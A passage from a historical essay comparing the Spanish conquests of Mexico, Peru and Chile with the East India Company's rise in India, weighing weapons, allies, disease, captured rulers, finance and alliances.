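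In their first battle, the wind let the brigantines sail straight through a mass of canoes, and Cortés reported that they sank a huge number. He called the brigantines the key to the war. Afterwards they protected the columns on the causeways from canoe attacks and intercepted boats bringing food into the city, whose aqueduct the besiegers had already cut. They gave Cortés the kind of control over the water that had saved the Portuguese forts, but he could never have got the ships to the lake without the Tlaxcalans.

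The defenders learned fast. Their canoes zigzagged so that the gunners could not aim, and once they lured two of the brigantines into the shallows and captured them. They made extra-long spears to use against horsemen. Captured weapons helped them less. Townsend says they had some Spanish prisoners shoot crossbows for them, or perhaps teach them how, but the bolts went astray. They had neither the skill nor the ammunition to use a captured cannon, so they sank it in the lake.

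At one point the defenders took about forty Spaniards alive and sacrificed them, and many of Cortés's allies went home. They came back within weeks, and the besiegers resumed their advance, pulling down houses so that nobody could attack them from the roofs. On 13 August a brigantine caught Cuauhtemoc's canoe as he tried to leave the city. By then hunger and disease had killed a large part of the population.

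### Peru from Cajamarca to Vilcabamba, 1532–72

The Inca empire stretched along the Andes from southern Colombia to Chile, and the Incas were a small minority of its population. *Conquest of the Incas* (Lakeman, 2025), a popular account, puts their number at about 100,000 in an empire of 8 to 10 million. Most of their subjects belonged to peoples they had conquered, in some cases only two or three generations earlier.

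The Inca emperor Huayna Capac died in the 1520s, and two of his sons, Huascar and Atahualpa, went to war over the succession. The archaeologist Elizabeth Arkush describes armies of hundreds of thousands of foot soldiers, supplied from state storehouses along a huge road network. By late 1532 Atahualpa's generals had defeated Huascar near Cuzco, the capital, and taken him prisoner. Atahualpa was with an army near Cajamarca, in the northern highlands, when Francisco Pizarro marched up from the coast. Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest* puts Pizarro's force at 168 men.

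*Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca* (Covey 2019) reconstructs the encounter from eyewitness accounts. Pizarro sent gifts and offered to fight Atahualpa's enemies. Atahualpa served the visitors maize beer, which to an Inca meant they were now his subjects, and agreed to meet Pizarro the next day. The Spaniards spent the night expecting an attack, and one witness remembered men wetting themselves from fear. They hid their horsemen in the buildings around the town square and put their guns on a platform.

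Atahualpa arrived by litter late in the afternoon of 16 November. Some of his attendants had slings, but his veteran soldiers were not with him. A friar spoke to him about Christianity, and he rejected the book the friar was holding. Pizarro then gave the signal. The horsemen rode out into the crowd, and the foot soldiers hacked at the litter's bearers until it fell and Pizarro took Atahualpa alive. Covey objects to calling this a battle, since the Spaniards used peace talks to set up an ambush.

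Atahualpa offered to fill a large room with gold and two more with silver in return for his freedom. The Spaniards let him keep governing from captivity, and during that time his men murdered Huascar. His generals did not attack while he was a hostage, which gave Pizarro's partner, Diego de Almagro, time to arrive with about 150 more men. In July 1533 the Spaniards accused Atahualpa of plotting against them, though Covey says they had little evidence, and executed him. Pizarro immediately named another Inca prince as ruler.

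Pizarro could now present himself to Huascar's supporters as the man who had removed their enemy Atahualpa. The Huancas, Cañaris and Chachapoyas, subject peoples with grievances against the Incas or against Atahualpa in particular, sent warriors and porters. With their help he took Cuzco from Atahualpa's general Quizquiz in November. There he recognised Manco, a young half-brother of Huascar and Atahualpa, as the new emperor, and Manco's men helped the Spaniards chase Quizquiz northwards.

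Pizarro's brothers treated Manco so badly that in 1536 he escaped from Cuzco and raised an army. His high priest urged him to attack at once, but according to HistoryNet, Manco waited for every contingent to arrive because he had fought beside the Spaniards and knew what their weapons and cavalry could do. In May a vast Inca army surrounded fewer than 200 Spaniards and their native auxiliaries in Cuzco. The Incas set fire to the city's thatched roofs and occupied the fortress above it, which the defenders later stormed and retook.

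A second Inca army marched on Lima, the new Spanish town on the coast. In the mountains it wiped out several columns that Pizarro had sent to relieve Cuzco, trapping them in gorges and rolling rocks down on them. At Lima it had to cross flat ground, where the Spanish cavalry killed its commander and many of his officers. In January 1537 Manco defeated about 100 Spaniards and thousands of auxiliaries at Ollantaytambo. The Spaniards could not ride up the steep terraces, and the Incas diverted a river onto the plain below to hamper the horses.

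Cuzco held out until reinforcements reached Peru from elsewhere in the Americas (Cartwright, 2022, *The Siege of Cusco in 1536-7*). Manco withdrew to Vilcabamba, in the forested mountains to the north-west, where he and his sons maintained an independent Inca state for 35 years.

For about half of that time the Spaniards were also fighting one another. In *Plata y sangre*, Espino López (2018) dates these wars from 1537 to 1554 and notes that 560 horses took part in the battle of Las Salinas in 1538, more than eight times as many as Pizarro had taken to Cajamarca. The conquerors were as divided as the Incas had been in 1532, but no outside power could play one faction off against the other. The Incas of Vilcabamba were too few, and many of the peoples around them did not want them to return. In 1572 the viceroy Francisco de Toledo sent an army into Vilcabamba, captured the last ruler, Túpac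 Amaru, and executed him in Cuzco. After overthrowing Atahualpa in one afternoon, the Spaniards had taken another forty years to establish their rule over Peru.

### Steel and horses

Historians generally give four reasons for these victories: weapons, local allies, disease and the capture of rulers. The military historian John Guilmartin, who wrote *The Cutting Edge*, an essay on the fall of the Incas, is the best-known advocate of the weapons explanation. In a passage that Far Outliers (2012) reproduces, he accepts that no single factor explains Spanish success in combat, but argues that the other factors could take effect only because Spanish hand-held weapons were so effective.

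He means swords and lances rather than guns. PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas*, which presents the biologist Jared Diamond's case, notes that Pizarro had only about a dozen handguns. Espino López adds that these took two to five minutes to reload, powder was scarce and nearly all the cannon were light. Crossbows were often more useful, since native auxiliaries could make thousands of bolts for them. A steel sword was long enough to reach and kill a man who had no comparable weapon. Inca clubs could bruise and wound a Spaniard in a steel helmet and mail but rarely killed him, while the Incas' quilted armour did not stop steel.

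Cortés wrote in a letter that, after his expulsion from Tenochtitlan, he fought in open battle for several weeks before any of his men died of wounds. Townsend estimates that 200 Spaniards in formation could withstand masses of enemies. Mexica archers could shoot six times as fast as a Spanish gunner, but their arrows did little harm to men in metal armour.

Most of this fighting was hand to hand, where Lanchester's linear law applies and a larger army has less of an advantage. Soldiers who are hard to kill can therefore keep winning until they are exhausted. Horses increased the Spanish advantage because riders could break into a crowd, scatter it and ride down those who fled.

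Before Cajamarca, a local chief who had been among the Spaniards warned one of Atahualpa's relatives about horses that ran like the wind and swords that could cut a man in half. The Incas were more impressed by how few Spaniards there were. They expected to kill the horses with lances, since the animals carried no weapons.

They were wrong at Cajamarca, but their plan would have been reasonable elsewhere. Espino López rejects the historian John Hemming's description of the horse as the tank of the conquest, partly because of the roads. The Incas had built them for llamas, with long stone staircases straight up the mountainsides. The steps ruined horses' hooves, and riders had to dismount and lead their animals while soldiers at the top threw stones at them. In Mexico, too, ambushes in narrow passes killed more than forty Spaniards on at least two occasions. Steel and horses won battles on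 level ground, but the Spaniards lost heavily in gorges, on stairways and on the causeways of Tenochtitlan.

### Local allies

In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Matthew Restall stresses that native and black fighters vastly outnumbered the conquistadors. He argues that native people saw the conquest as their own civil war, in which the Spaniards were important but secondary. Ross Hassig, an anthropologist who has written on Aztec warfare, similarly argues that in Mexico the Spaniards broke holes in the enemy's line, and their far more numerous allies poured through and did most of the fighting.

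Recent work goes further in the same direction. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews eight books on the conquests. In one, the historian Stefan Rinke treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger war among the peoples of Mexico, some of whom joined the Spaniards because they found them useful. Restall himself now regrets the phrase "native allies", because it was often the local leaders who recruited the Spaniards.

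Townsend agrees that without allies the Spaniards would have starved or lost to greater numbers, but she thinks Spanish technology explains why the allies stayed. The Tlaxcalans made peace after watching their villages burn. Townsend also suspects that allies returned during the siege because they were counting Spanish reinforcements. In Cortés's letter, their return comes straight after news of another ship with powder and crossbows. The usual explanation is that Mexica priests had promised a great victory within eight days, and the allies came back when it did not happen.

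This is persuasive for the towns that changed sides late, but it does not explain why Tlaxcala sheltered the Spaniards who arrived there in July 1520. The Spaniards had just lost hundreds of men and all their cannon, and most of the new ships had not yet come. If the Tlaxcalans had acted only out of fear of Spanish weapons, this was the time to kill them. Tlaxcala probably sheltered them because the Mexica were still the greater danger and would punish it for having helped Cortés.

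The evidence also cannot show whether weapons or allies mattered more, because neither had succeeded without the other. Tlaxcala had fought the Mexica for decades without defeating them, and the Spaniards alone could not have fed themselves, carried their ships or blockaded Tenochtitlan. Cortés wrote that people in the city fled at the sight of his allies but "would have had no fear of them" without the Spaniards.

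The allies could have turned on the 900 Spaniards after Tenochtitlan fell, but they came from dozens of separate states, and each had more to fear from its neighbours than from a few hundred foreigners whose friendship might protect it. Many went on to fight for the Spaniards elsewhere. According to one of the books Dyck reviews, Tlaxcalans and other Mexicans far outnumbered the Spaniards who invaded Guatemala in the 1520s. The Kaqchikels, a Maya people, joined that invasion to defeat their K'iche neighbours. They then revolted against the Spaniards twice, but by then the K'iche were already beaten, and the Spaniards put down both revolts.

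### Disease

The peoples of the Americas had no immunity to smallpox, measles or other diseases from across the Atlantic, and epidemics killed a large majority of them in the century after contact. Restall puts epidemic disease first among the five factors he thinks best explain the conquests, according to SuperSummary's guide to his book. How much disease affected the fighting itself is less obvious and depends on timing.

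In Mexico, Cortés had already defeated Tlaxcala, entered Tenochtitlan and lost it before smallpox reached the city, so disease cannot explain how he got in. It may help explain why he won in 1521. The epidemic killed many of the defenders and left them with their third ruler within a year, just when they most needed to hold their remaining subjects together. But it also spread among Cortés's allies and killed one of the chief lords of Tlaxcala. Townsend concludes that disease did not decide the war, since both sides suffered. This goes a little too far, because a crowded city under blockade probably suffered more than an army that could draw fresh men from the countryside. The Spaniards hardly suffered at all, since most of them had survived smallpox in childhood.

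In Peru, disease probably had its main effect before Pizarro arrived. Many historians believe that smallpox travelled overland ahead of the Spaniards and killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir, which set off the civil war. If so, an epidemic divided the empire several years before 168 Spaniards took advantage of the division. But the accounts of Huayna Capac's death were written years later and disagree about the symptoms, so some scholars doubt that it was smallpox. In any case, enough people survived the 1520s for Atahualpa and Manco to raise very large armies in the 1530s.

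Disease probably helped the Spaniards rule more than it helped them conquer. Each later epidemic left fewer people who could revolt, while Spanish settlers kept arriving. History News Network warns against using disease as a blanket explanation for the colonial history of the Americas, since it can hide how differently peoples fared.

### Captured rulers

Europeans had captured rulers long before Cortés did. Covey points out that Spanish soldiers knew the practice from ballads about medieval heroes and from recent news. The emperor Charles V's troops had captured the king of France in 1525 and forced the pope to surrender in 1527, and both men won their freedom with money and political concessions. Covey therefore thinks Pizarro's men saw Atahualpa as a source of ransom and did not imagine they had conquered an empire.

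The results depended heavily on who the prisoner was. Moctezuma's arrest probably helped Cortés to convince Narváez's soldiers that he controlled Mexico. But it did not give him control of the Mexica, who replaced their captive ruler as soon as he told them to stop fighting. Atahualpa was a more valuable hostage, because he had just won a civil war and his generals had nobody else to follow. His captivity brought the Spaniards eight months of safety, a fortune in gold and silver, and time for reinforcements to arrive. But it did not give them a lasting hold on Peru. Manco, whom Pizarro himself had chosen as emperor, led the most dangerous revolt.

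The captures of Cuauhtemoc in 1521 and Túpac Amaru in 1572 did end wars, but by then Cuauhtemoc ruled a ruined city and Túpac Amaru a small state that had just lost its capital. Capturing a ruler either finished off a nearly defeated enemy or gained the Spaniards time, and they needed an army of allies to use that time.

A central government was also valuable to the invaders because the Mexica and the Incas had spent generations getting millions of people used to delivering goods and labour to a distant capital. Arkush describes an Inca tax bureaucracy that grew along with the empire. Once the Spaniards had replaced the people at the top, they could collect much of the same tribute and labour through the same local lords, so they did not have to build a system of rule from nothing with a few hundred men.

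### Chile, where there was nobody to capture

Pedro de Valdivia, a veteran of the wars in Italy and Peru, asked Pizarro in 1539 for permission to conquer Chile. He founded Santiago in 1541 and later crossed the Biobío River into the country of the Mapuche. They were farmers who lived in scattered settlements, with no cities and no king. Groups of related families had their own chiefs, and in wartime several groups chose a common commander. The Incas had earlier tried to expand into this region and failed, as the Spaniards later would.

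In December 1553 the Mapuche killed Valdivia and about fifty of his men at Tucapel. Chroniclers credit the victory to Lautaro, a young Mapuche who had worked with Valdivia's horses and knew that they tired. They say he sent in one group of warriors after another, so that the Spaniards always faced fresh men. The Spaniards killed Lautaro in 1557 and executed another commander, Caupolicán, the next year. The Mapuche chose new leaders and kept fighting.

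The Mapuche also acquired horses. Espino López notes that the Spaniards used proportionally far more horses in Chile than in Mexico or Peru, but that the horses were not decisive and the war dragged on, partly because the Mapuche rode too. The Mexica could not master crossbows or cannon in the two years before their city fell. Inca soldiers had more time and made some progress, and Dyck reports that they captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. The Mapuche had decades, and by the end of the century they could field hundreds of horsemen.

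In December 1598 the governor of Chile, Martín García Óñez de Loyola, camped at Curalaba with about fifty Spaniards and a few hundred native auxiliaries. Mapuche horsemen led by Pelantaro attacked at dawn and killed him and almost all the Spaniards. Twenty-six years earlier, as a captain in Toledo's army, Óñez de Loyola had captured Túpac Amaru, which ended the last Inca state. The governor's death set off a general rising. Within six years the Spaniards had lost or abandoned all their mainland towns south of the Biobío, and the river remained a frontier until well into the nineteenth century.

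In Chile the Spaniards had steel, cavalry and local allies, including some Mapuche groups, and severe epidemics struck the Mapuche from the 1550s. Even together, these advantages were not enough for conquest. The most obvious difference from Mexico and Peru is that the Mapuche had no central authority. No chief could surrender on behalf of the others, and the Spaniards found no tribute system to take over, so they had to subdue each valley separately and leave soldiers to hold it. The resistance also lasted long enough for the Mapuche to match the Spanish cavalry.

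But Chile differed from Peru in other ways too, which makes it an imperfect test. It was poor and remote, much of the south was wet forest, and it attracted few settlers. If Mapuche land had been rich in silver, the crown might have sent enough men to conquer it. A shortage of Spaniards is harder to accept as the full explanation, however, because the Incas had failed earlier with far larger armies within marching distance. Distance and forest were obstacles for them too.

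The Mapuche were also divided, but this did not help the Spaniards as it had in Mexico. The rivals in Mexico were organised states with large armies, and many of them hated the same overlord. One agreement with Tlaxcala brought Cortés tens of thousands of soldiers, while an agreement with a Mapuche chief brought the men of a few settlements and did not bind the people in the next valley.

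## The East India Company in India, 1746–1818

Eighteenth-century India, unlike southern Chile, had tax systems that a conqueror could take over. The Mughal Empire, which had taxed most of the subcontinent, was breaking up into rival states, and each still had its tax collectors. Between 1746 and 1818 the East India Company grew from a London trading firm with a few fortified ports into the strongest power in India, relying mainly on Indian soldiers and money.

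### Merchants among the heirs of the Mughals

Elizabeth I of England chartered the East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. By the early eighteenth century it had three main settlements in India: Madras on the south-east coast, Bombay on the west coast and Calcutta in Bengal. It had gone to war with the Mughal Empire once, between 1686 and 1690, and lost. Its ships seized Mughal merchant vessels, but they could not protect its posts on land. Mughal forces drove its staff out of Bengal and besieged Bombay, and the Company had to ask the emperor Aurangzeb for pardon and pay a fine.

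The Mughal empire began to disintegrate soon after the emperor Aurangzeb died in 1707. Tirthankar Roy's *Rethinking the Origins of British India* (2010) describes two kinds of successor state. In Bengal, Awadh and Hyderabad, Mughal governors stayed loyal to the emperor in name but ran their provinces as their own. Elsewhere, military commanders and landlords set up new states, the most important being those of the Marathas in western India and Mysore in the south.

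The new states had strong armies but poor land, so they sent troops into the richer provinces to demand protection money. Rulers there often paid one army to keep a worse one away. The Marathas might have dominated this trade in protection, but in 1761 an Afghan army and its Indian allies defeated them badly at Panipat, north of Delhi. Indian rulers were already familiar with such arrangements when the Company began to hire out its own soldiers.

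### The Adyar, 1746

In September 1746, during a war between Britain and France, the French captured Madras. The nawab, or ruler, of the surrounding Carnatic region expected them to hand the town to him. When they refused, he sent his son Mahfuz Khan with about 10,000 men to take it. On 2 November a party from the garrison came out to face Mahfuz Khan's cavalry, then opened its ranks to reveal two field guns. History of War's *Battle of Madras, 2 November 1746* reports that the guns struck down seventy horsemen and that panic spread to the whole army.

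Two days later Mahfuz Khan tried to stop another French force from reaching Madras. He held a strong position behind the River Adyar. History of War's *Battle of St. Thome, 4 November 1746* puts the French at 250 Europeans and 700 sepoys, who were Indian infantry trained in the European way. Their Swiss commander, Paradis, had them attack across the river, fire one volley and charge with bayonets. The nawab's army broke and fled into the nearby town of St Thomé, where troops from Madras attacked the fleeing soldiers from behind.

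The Indians outnumbered the French by more than ten to one, so under Lanchester's square law each of Paradis's men would have had to be about 110 times as effective as an opponent to match them. They were certainly not that much better at killing. In Lanchester's model the losing side fights to the last man, but the Indian army ran away after one volley. The French advantage was that their men stayed together under attack while their opponents did not.

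Drill made this possible. A smoothbore musket was so inaccurate that a man firing alone at any distance would probably miss. Officers therefore lined their men up two or three deep and had them fire together at short range, so that one volley could knock down the front of an attack. They could also have parts of the line fire in turn, so that some muskets were always loaded. A trained soldier could fire two or three times a minute, and his bayonet let him fight hand to hand and hold off cavalry without help from pikemen. Soldiers had to practise loading, marching and turning until they could do all three under fire without breaking the line.

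Light field guns on wheeled carriages moved with the infantry and could fire several times a minute. History of War repeats a claim that the French guns fired fifteen times a minute and the nawab's four times an hour. The French figure seems too high for muzzle-loading guns, but the Indian one is plausible. Gordon's *The limited adoption of European-style military forces by eighteenth century rulers* describes Mughal cannon that fired only a couple of times an hour and were too heavy to follow a battle. In the seventeenth century, an Indian horseman could shoot six arrows in the time it took to fire a matchlock, an older musket lit by a burning cord.

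Indian rulers could see what had happened at the Adyar, but few reorganised their armies quickly. Gordon attributes this to the position of cavalry in Indian society. Families who supplied horsemen received hereditary shares of the local taxes, along with robes and other honours, and they policed the countryside for the ruler. Infantry had low pay and little prestige. The obvious way for a ruler to fund a drilled infantry army was to take tax rights from the families he depended on.

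Indian soldiers learned drill easily. The historian Kaushik Roy, writing in Nuova Antologia Militare's *Storia Militare Moderna (6)* (2025), traces the sepoys to the French East India Company, which began training Indian infantry in the 1740s. The British began doing the same in 1747. A sepoy cost less than half as much as a European soldier and coped better with the climate. However, the British Company gave officers' commissions only to Europeans, and the most senior sepoy ranked below the most junior European officer.

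### Command of the sea against the French

Drill could not settle the contest between the French and British companies, because both had drilled troops. From 1749 they hired out their troops to rival Indian claimants in the south in return for land and money. The battle of Wandiwash decided the struggle in 1760. Each side had a drilled force of roughly 4,000 men there, and more than half of the British force was Indian.

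The British could reinforce their troops by sea more reliably than the French could. In the winter of 1758–59 the French besieged Madras, but they gave up as soon as British ships arrived with fresh troops. The French squadron fought three battles against the Royal Navy off that coast, then left for Mauritius in the autumn of 1759 and did not return. After the battle of Wandiwash, the British blockaded Pondicherry, the French headquarters, by land and sea, and hunger forced it to surrender in January 1761.

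### Plassey, 1757

The Company's army also reached Bengal by sea. In June 1756 the new nawab, Siraj ud-Daula, captured Calcutta after a quarrel over its fortifications and the Company's trading privileges. The Madras government sent about 2,400 soldiers north under Robert Clive, a former clerk, with a squadron of the Royal Navy under Admiral Charles Watson. They retook Calcutta in January 1757, and in March Watson's warships helped capture Chandernagore, the French settlement upriver.

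By then several powerful people at Siraj's court wanted to replace him, including Mir Jafar, one of his senior commanders, and the Jagat Seths, the bankers who handled much of the government's money. The Company agreed to make Mir Jafar nawab, and he promised nearly 18 million rupees to the Company and the inhabitants of Calcutta, with more for the army and navy. Amir Chand, a merchant who had carried messages between the two sides, threatened to expose the plot unless he got a share. Clive prepared two versions of the treaty and showed Amir Chand the false one, which promised him a share.

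The armies met at Plassey on 23 June. Roy puts the nawab's army at about 50,000 men and cites a Dutch traveller who put the Company's at 3,000, including 900 Europeans. But Mir Jafar and two other commanders in the plot kept their troops out of the fighting, so Clive fought perhaps 12,000 men. Under the square law, his men would have had to be nearly 280 times as effective as their opponents to match the whole army, but only 16 times as effective to match those who fought. Rain soaked the nawab's gunpowder while the Company's gunners kept theirs dry, and a cannonball killed one of Siraj's most loyal commanders. Siraj fled, and only about twenty of Clive's men were killed.

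The historian K. M. Panikkar, whom Roy quotes, called Plassey "a transaction, not a battle." That is mostly right, but the transaction depended on Clive's army surviving long enough for the conspirators to change sides safely. Mir Jafar watched for most of the day without committing himself, and if the Company's line had broken in the morning, he would have had good reason to stay loyal to Siraj.

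Historians disagree about how much the bankers mattered. In an interview reported by Counterview (2019), William Dalrymple treats Indian financiers as a major reason for the Company's rise, naming bankers in Benares, Patna and Allahabad as well as the Jagat Seths. Roy thinks this argument partly reverses cause and effect, since bankers usually lend to governments that already look likely to last. He adds that Indian rulers depended just as heavily on private lenders. Dalrymple's argument is stronger for Plassey, because the Jagat Seths joined the plot when the Company ruled almost no territory. Roy's objection applies better to later decades, when the Company was a large and reliable borrower.

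### Buxar and the revenues of Bengal, 1764–65

Mir Jafar could not pay everything he had promised. In 1760 the Company replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Kasim, who gave the Company three districts whose taxes would pay for its troops. Mir Kasim then tried to become independent. He trained infantry in the European manner, made muskets and cannon, and objected to the Company's employees trading on their own account without paying duty. War broke out in 1763. Mir Kasim lost Bengal and fled to Awadh, where he allied with its ruler, Shuja ud-Daula, and the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam.

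Hector Munro beat their combined army at Buxar, on the Ganges, in October 1764. He had about 7,000 men, nearly 90 per cent of them Indian, against perhaps 40,000. Unlike at Plassey, the Company had not arranged for most of the enemy to stand aside, and Munro lost more than 800 killed and wounded.

In August 1765 Shah Alam granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, in return for a yearly payment. Dalrymple, in an essay on Transcend, calls this an involuntary privatisation, since the emperor had just lost a war to the Company. The Company now had the land tax of more than 20 million people, whereas the Portuguese had relied largely on customs duties from a string of ports.

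### Taxes that paid for soldiers

Clive returned most of Awadh to Shuja ud-Daula, who paid an indemnity and became an ally. The Company concentrated on Bengal, where its income rose slowly at first. A famine in 1770 killed a large part of the population and reversed some of the early gains. Roy estimates that Bengal's revenue still rose from nearly £2 million under the last nawabs to more than £5 million 25 years after the takeover. He attributes the whole increase to the Company taking more from the landlords, since the land produced no more than before.

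Landlords called zamindars collected taxes from the peasants and passed part of the money to the government. Earlier rulers had sent armed men against zamindars who fell behind, but rarely took their estates. The Company recognised the zamindars as owners and set up courts to protect their property, but it auctioned the land of anyone who failed to pay. Its Permanent Settlement of 1793 made this system the general rule. Bankers and officials bought many of the estates, and within a few years landlords with their own soldiers had disappeared from Bengal.

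Roy estimated the annual revenues of the Company and the Peshwa, the hereditary chief minister at Poona who led the Maratha states. The figures are in millions of pounds.

| | About 1764 | 1800 | 1818 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company territories | 3 | 8 | 13 |
| Peshwa's territories | 4 | 4 | 1.6 |

The money paid for a much larger army. The Company had 3,000 men at Plassey, about 70,000 late in the eighteenth century and 153,000 by 1808, though the Plassey figure covers only one field force and the last covers the whole standing army. Europeans remained a small minority at the top. Roy assumes that an infantryman in Mysore earned between 50 and 100 rupees a year at the end of the eighteenth century. At the higher rate, wages for 10,000 men would have come to a million rupees, or something over £100,000. This was about 4 or 5 per cent of what Roy thinks Bengal yielded in 1764, but it excludes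 the cost of officers, guns and supplies.

Other rulers also paid for the Company's soldiers, whom they accepted for their defence under what the British called subsidiary alliances. Roy calculates that these payments took about 74 per cent of Awadh's revenue in the late 1780s and early 1790s. This left the ruler too poor to keep an adequate army of his own. In 1801 the Company took about half of Awadh's territory in place of the money, and so gained another large body of taxpayers.

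The Company spent an average of 81 per cent of its own revenue on war in 1796–97, almost exactly the proportion the Peshwa spent around 1780. Its advantage therefore did not come simply from devoting a larger share of revenue to war. The Company's spending brought it more territory and tax, while the Peshwa's income stagnated and then collapsed. Welsch (2022) argues that the army became so influential that the Company's government at times came close to a "stratocracy", a state ruled by its army.

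### Mysore and the Marathas catch up

Bengal's money became essential to the Company because drill alone was soon not enough. Indian rulers quickly adopted new weapons and tactics, although most of the innovations came from the West, as Hoffman notes in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World* (2012).

Haidar Ali, who took control of Mysore in 1761, began as the commander of fifty horsemen and 200 foot soldiers. According to Kaushik Roy, he set up an arsenal with French craftsmen in 1755 and had about 210 European mercenaries, mostly French, by 1767. By then he also had 12,000 regular infantry with European muskets and 11,000 light cavalry. He tried to build up a navy too, with a dockyard at Mangalore and about thirty coastal warships, but these could not face the Royal Navy, which destroyed much of his fleet in 1780. He did far better on land. His cavalry reached the outskirts of Madras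 in 1769 and frightened the Company into signing a treaty that promised to help him if anyone attacked him, but the Company did nothing when the Marathas attacked soon afterwards.

The Marathas defeated a Company army at Wadgaon. In 1778 the Bombay government sent about 4,000 soldiers towards Poona to install a Peshwa of its choice. They crossed the mountains at less than a mile a day. Maratha cavalry cut off their supplies, and when the column turned back in January 1779, a far larger army surrounded it. Drill helped the infantry and guns hold off the Maratha horsemen, but the column could not escape. Its commanders agreed at Wadgaon to give up everything Bombay had taken since 1773. Their superiors later refused to honour the agreement.

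In July 1780 Haidar invaded the Carnatic. In September he and his son Tipu caught a detachment under Colonel William Baillie at Pollilur, west of Madras. They surrounded it with cavalry, bombarded it with cannon and iron-cased rockets, and blew up its ammunition carts. They killed or captured almost all of Baillie's 3,800 men. Hector Munro, the victor of Buxar, was only a few miles away with the main Madras army. He threw his heavy guns into a temple tank and retreated.

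Help from Bengal saved Madras. Warren Hastings, the governor-general at Calcutta, sent General Eyre Coote south by sea with soldiers and money. Many of Bengal's sepoys were high-caste Hindus who believed that a sea voyage would pollute them, so several battalions marched hundreds of miles down the coast instead. Coote won the main battles of 1781 but had too little cavalry to catch Haidar. The war ended in 1784, and both sides returned their conquests. The Company had lost an army at Pollilur and nearly lost Madras, but Haidar could not reach its income from Bengal.

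The Maratha ruler Mahadji Sindhia went furthest in copying the Company's army. From 1784 he employed Benoît de Boigne, an officer from Savoy, who raised drilled infantry for him and cast cannon. Sindhia assigned a whole district's taxes to the force's upkeep, and it eventually reached about 40,000 men with more than 400 guns.

Arthur Wellesley, the future Duke of Wellington, fought a Maratha army at Assaye on 23 September 1803. He attacked with about 4,500 regular troops, and nearly 1,600 of them, more than a third, were killed or wounded. RUSI's *The Anglo-Maratha Campaigns and the Contest for India*, a review of a book by Randolf Cooper, credits his victory to opportunistic bayonet and cavalry charges rather than superior firepower. Cooper also found that Maratha artillery was deadly and that Maratha sepoys were often excellent soldiers. In 1746, French troops had beaten 10,000 men with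 one volley. By 1803 the Company could still win such battles, but it needed enough men and money to survive losses like those at Assaye.

### Credit, pay and officers

The Company could not pay for its wars out of revenue, so it borrowed. Its debt rose from 120 per cent of yearly revenue in 1793 to more than 300 per cent in 1809. Cheap British credit alone does not explain its victories, because it raised about 90 per cent of its war finance in India, where its enemies also borrowed and interest rates were roughly double those in London. Roy attributes the Company's advantage to its growing revenue, which could support the debt. Interest and repayments took about a third of the Peshwa's net income in the 1760s. The Company's equivalent share fell from nearly 20 per cent to 12 per cent in the decade of the last Maratha war. By then the Maratha states were raising money by mortgaging their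 right to grant land.

Money also affected how soldiers behaved. The Company paid its regular troops in cash at known rates, and by the early nineteenth century it gave land or pensions to many long-serving soldiers. Haidar promised his cavalry fixed wages, but when money was short he cut the number of paid days and expected plunder to make up the difference. Maratha chiefs brought and paid their own troops, so they had a strong reason to keep them out of danger. Many Maratha horsemen also owned their mounts and received no compensation if they lost them, so although they were excellent raiders, they had little reason to charge a line of infantry.

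Sindhia's hired European officers created a different weakness, because the Company could make them a better offer. De Boigne left in 1795, and his successor, the Frenchman Pierre Perron, lacked the confidence of the new Sindhia, Daulat Rao, and of many of his own officers. When war came in 1803, the Company offered pay to British subjects who left Maratha service, and many accepted. Perron resigned within weeks and went over to the British with his fortune.

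Kaushik Roy puts less weight on finance. Maffi (2022), in *Una rivoluzione militare asiatica*, summarises and endorses his view that the Company won above all by adapting to Indian conditions, especially by using light cavalry equipped in the Indian style. Such cavalry would have addressed the problem that defeated the Bombay force in 1779 and frustrated Coote in 1781. But cavalry was expensive, and much of it came from Indian allies, so this explanation still depends on the Company's money and alliances.

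Tirthankar Roy calls the Company the only power whose revenue grew, but by his own estimates Mysore's rose from about £0.8 million in 1770 to £2.8 million in 1792. The growth came largely from conquest, and Roy doubts that Tipu Sultan's administrative reforms achieved much. Still, Mysore's revenue declined only after the Company and two Indian allies defeated Tipu and divided half of his territory among themselves, so any explanation of Mysore's fall has to account for that alliance.

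### Why the Indian states did not combine

In 1780 the Marathas, Haidar and the Nizam, the ruler of Hyderabad, agreed to fight the Company together. Hastings broke up the coalition by dealing with its members one at a time. He won over the Nizam by returning a disputed district, paid one Maratha ruler to keep his army out of Bengal, and made peace with the other Marathas in 1782. In 1783 the French commander Bussy wondered whether the three powers could still unite against the British. According to Rajmohan Gandhi's *Modern South India*, they were not interested in allying with one another.

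Ten years after the coalition of 1780, the Marathas and the Nizam joined the Company against Mysore. Scroll.in describes Tipu fighting them in the north and the British in the east, with hostile Travancore behind him. The Company needed this help in May 1791, when the governor-general, Lord Cornwallis, reached Tipu's capital, Seringapatam, but ran so short of food and draught animals that he had to destroy his siege guns and retreat. Maratha armies met him on the way with grain and cattle. The allies returned together the next year and forced Tipu to surrender half his lands.

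Historians have usually blamed short-sightedness for Indian rulers' failure to unite against the Company, arguing that the Marathas and the Nizam did not see that it would attack them next. The economists Mandar Oak and Anand Swamy offered a different explanation in the first version of *Commitment and Conquest* (2009). They began with an idea close to Waltz's theory, that military strength alone should have been a mixed blessing for the Company because it gave its neighbours a reason to unite. They argued that Indian rulers did not unite because they found the Company's promises more believable than one another's.

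Members of any alliance have to consider what their allies will do after victory. Suppose the Marathas and Mysore had together expelled the Company. Each would then have had a powerful neighbour that it had fought before and could not hold to its promises. If one expected the other to attack after the victory, it might have done better to side with the Company, provided the Company would not attack it instead. The argument therefore depends on why either would have trusted the Company not to attack.

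In *Myopia or strategic behavior*, Oak and Swamy (2012) study the negotiations before the war of 1790 and find that the Company's allies were not short-sighted and acted in their own interest. They argue that Pitt's India Act of 1784 had made the Company a safer partner by restricting its freedom to start wars without provocation. A governor-general who attacked a peaceful ally would now have to answer to London, and in 1790 Hastings was already on trial before Parliament for his conduct in India.

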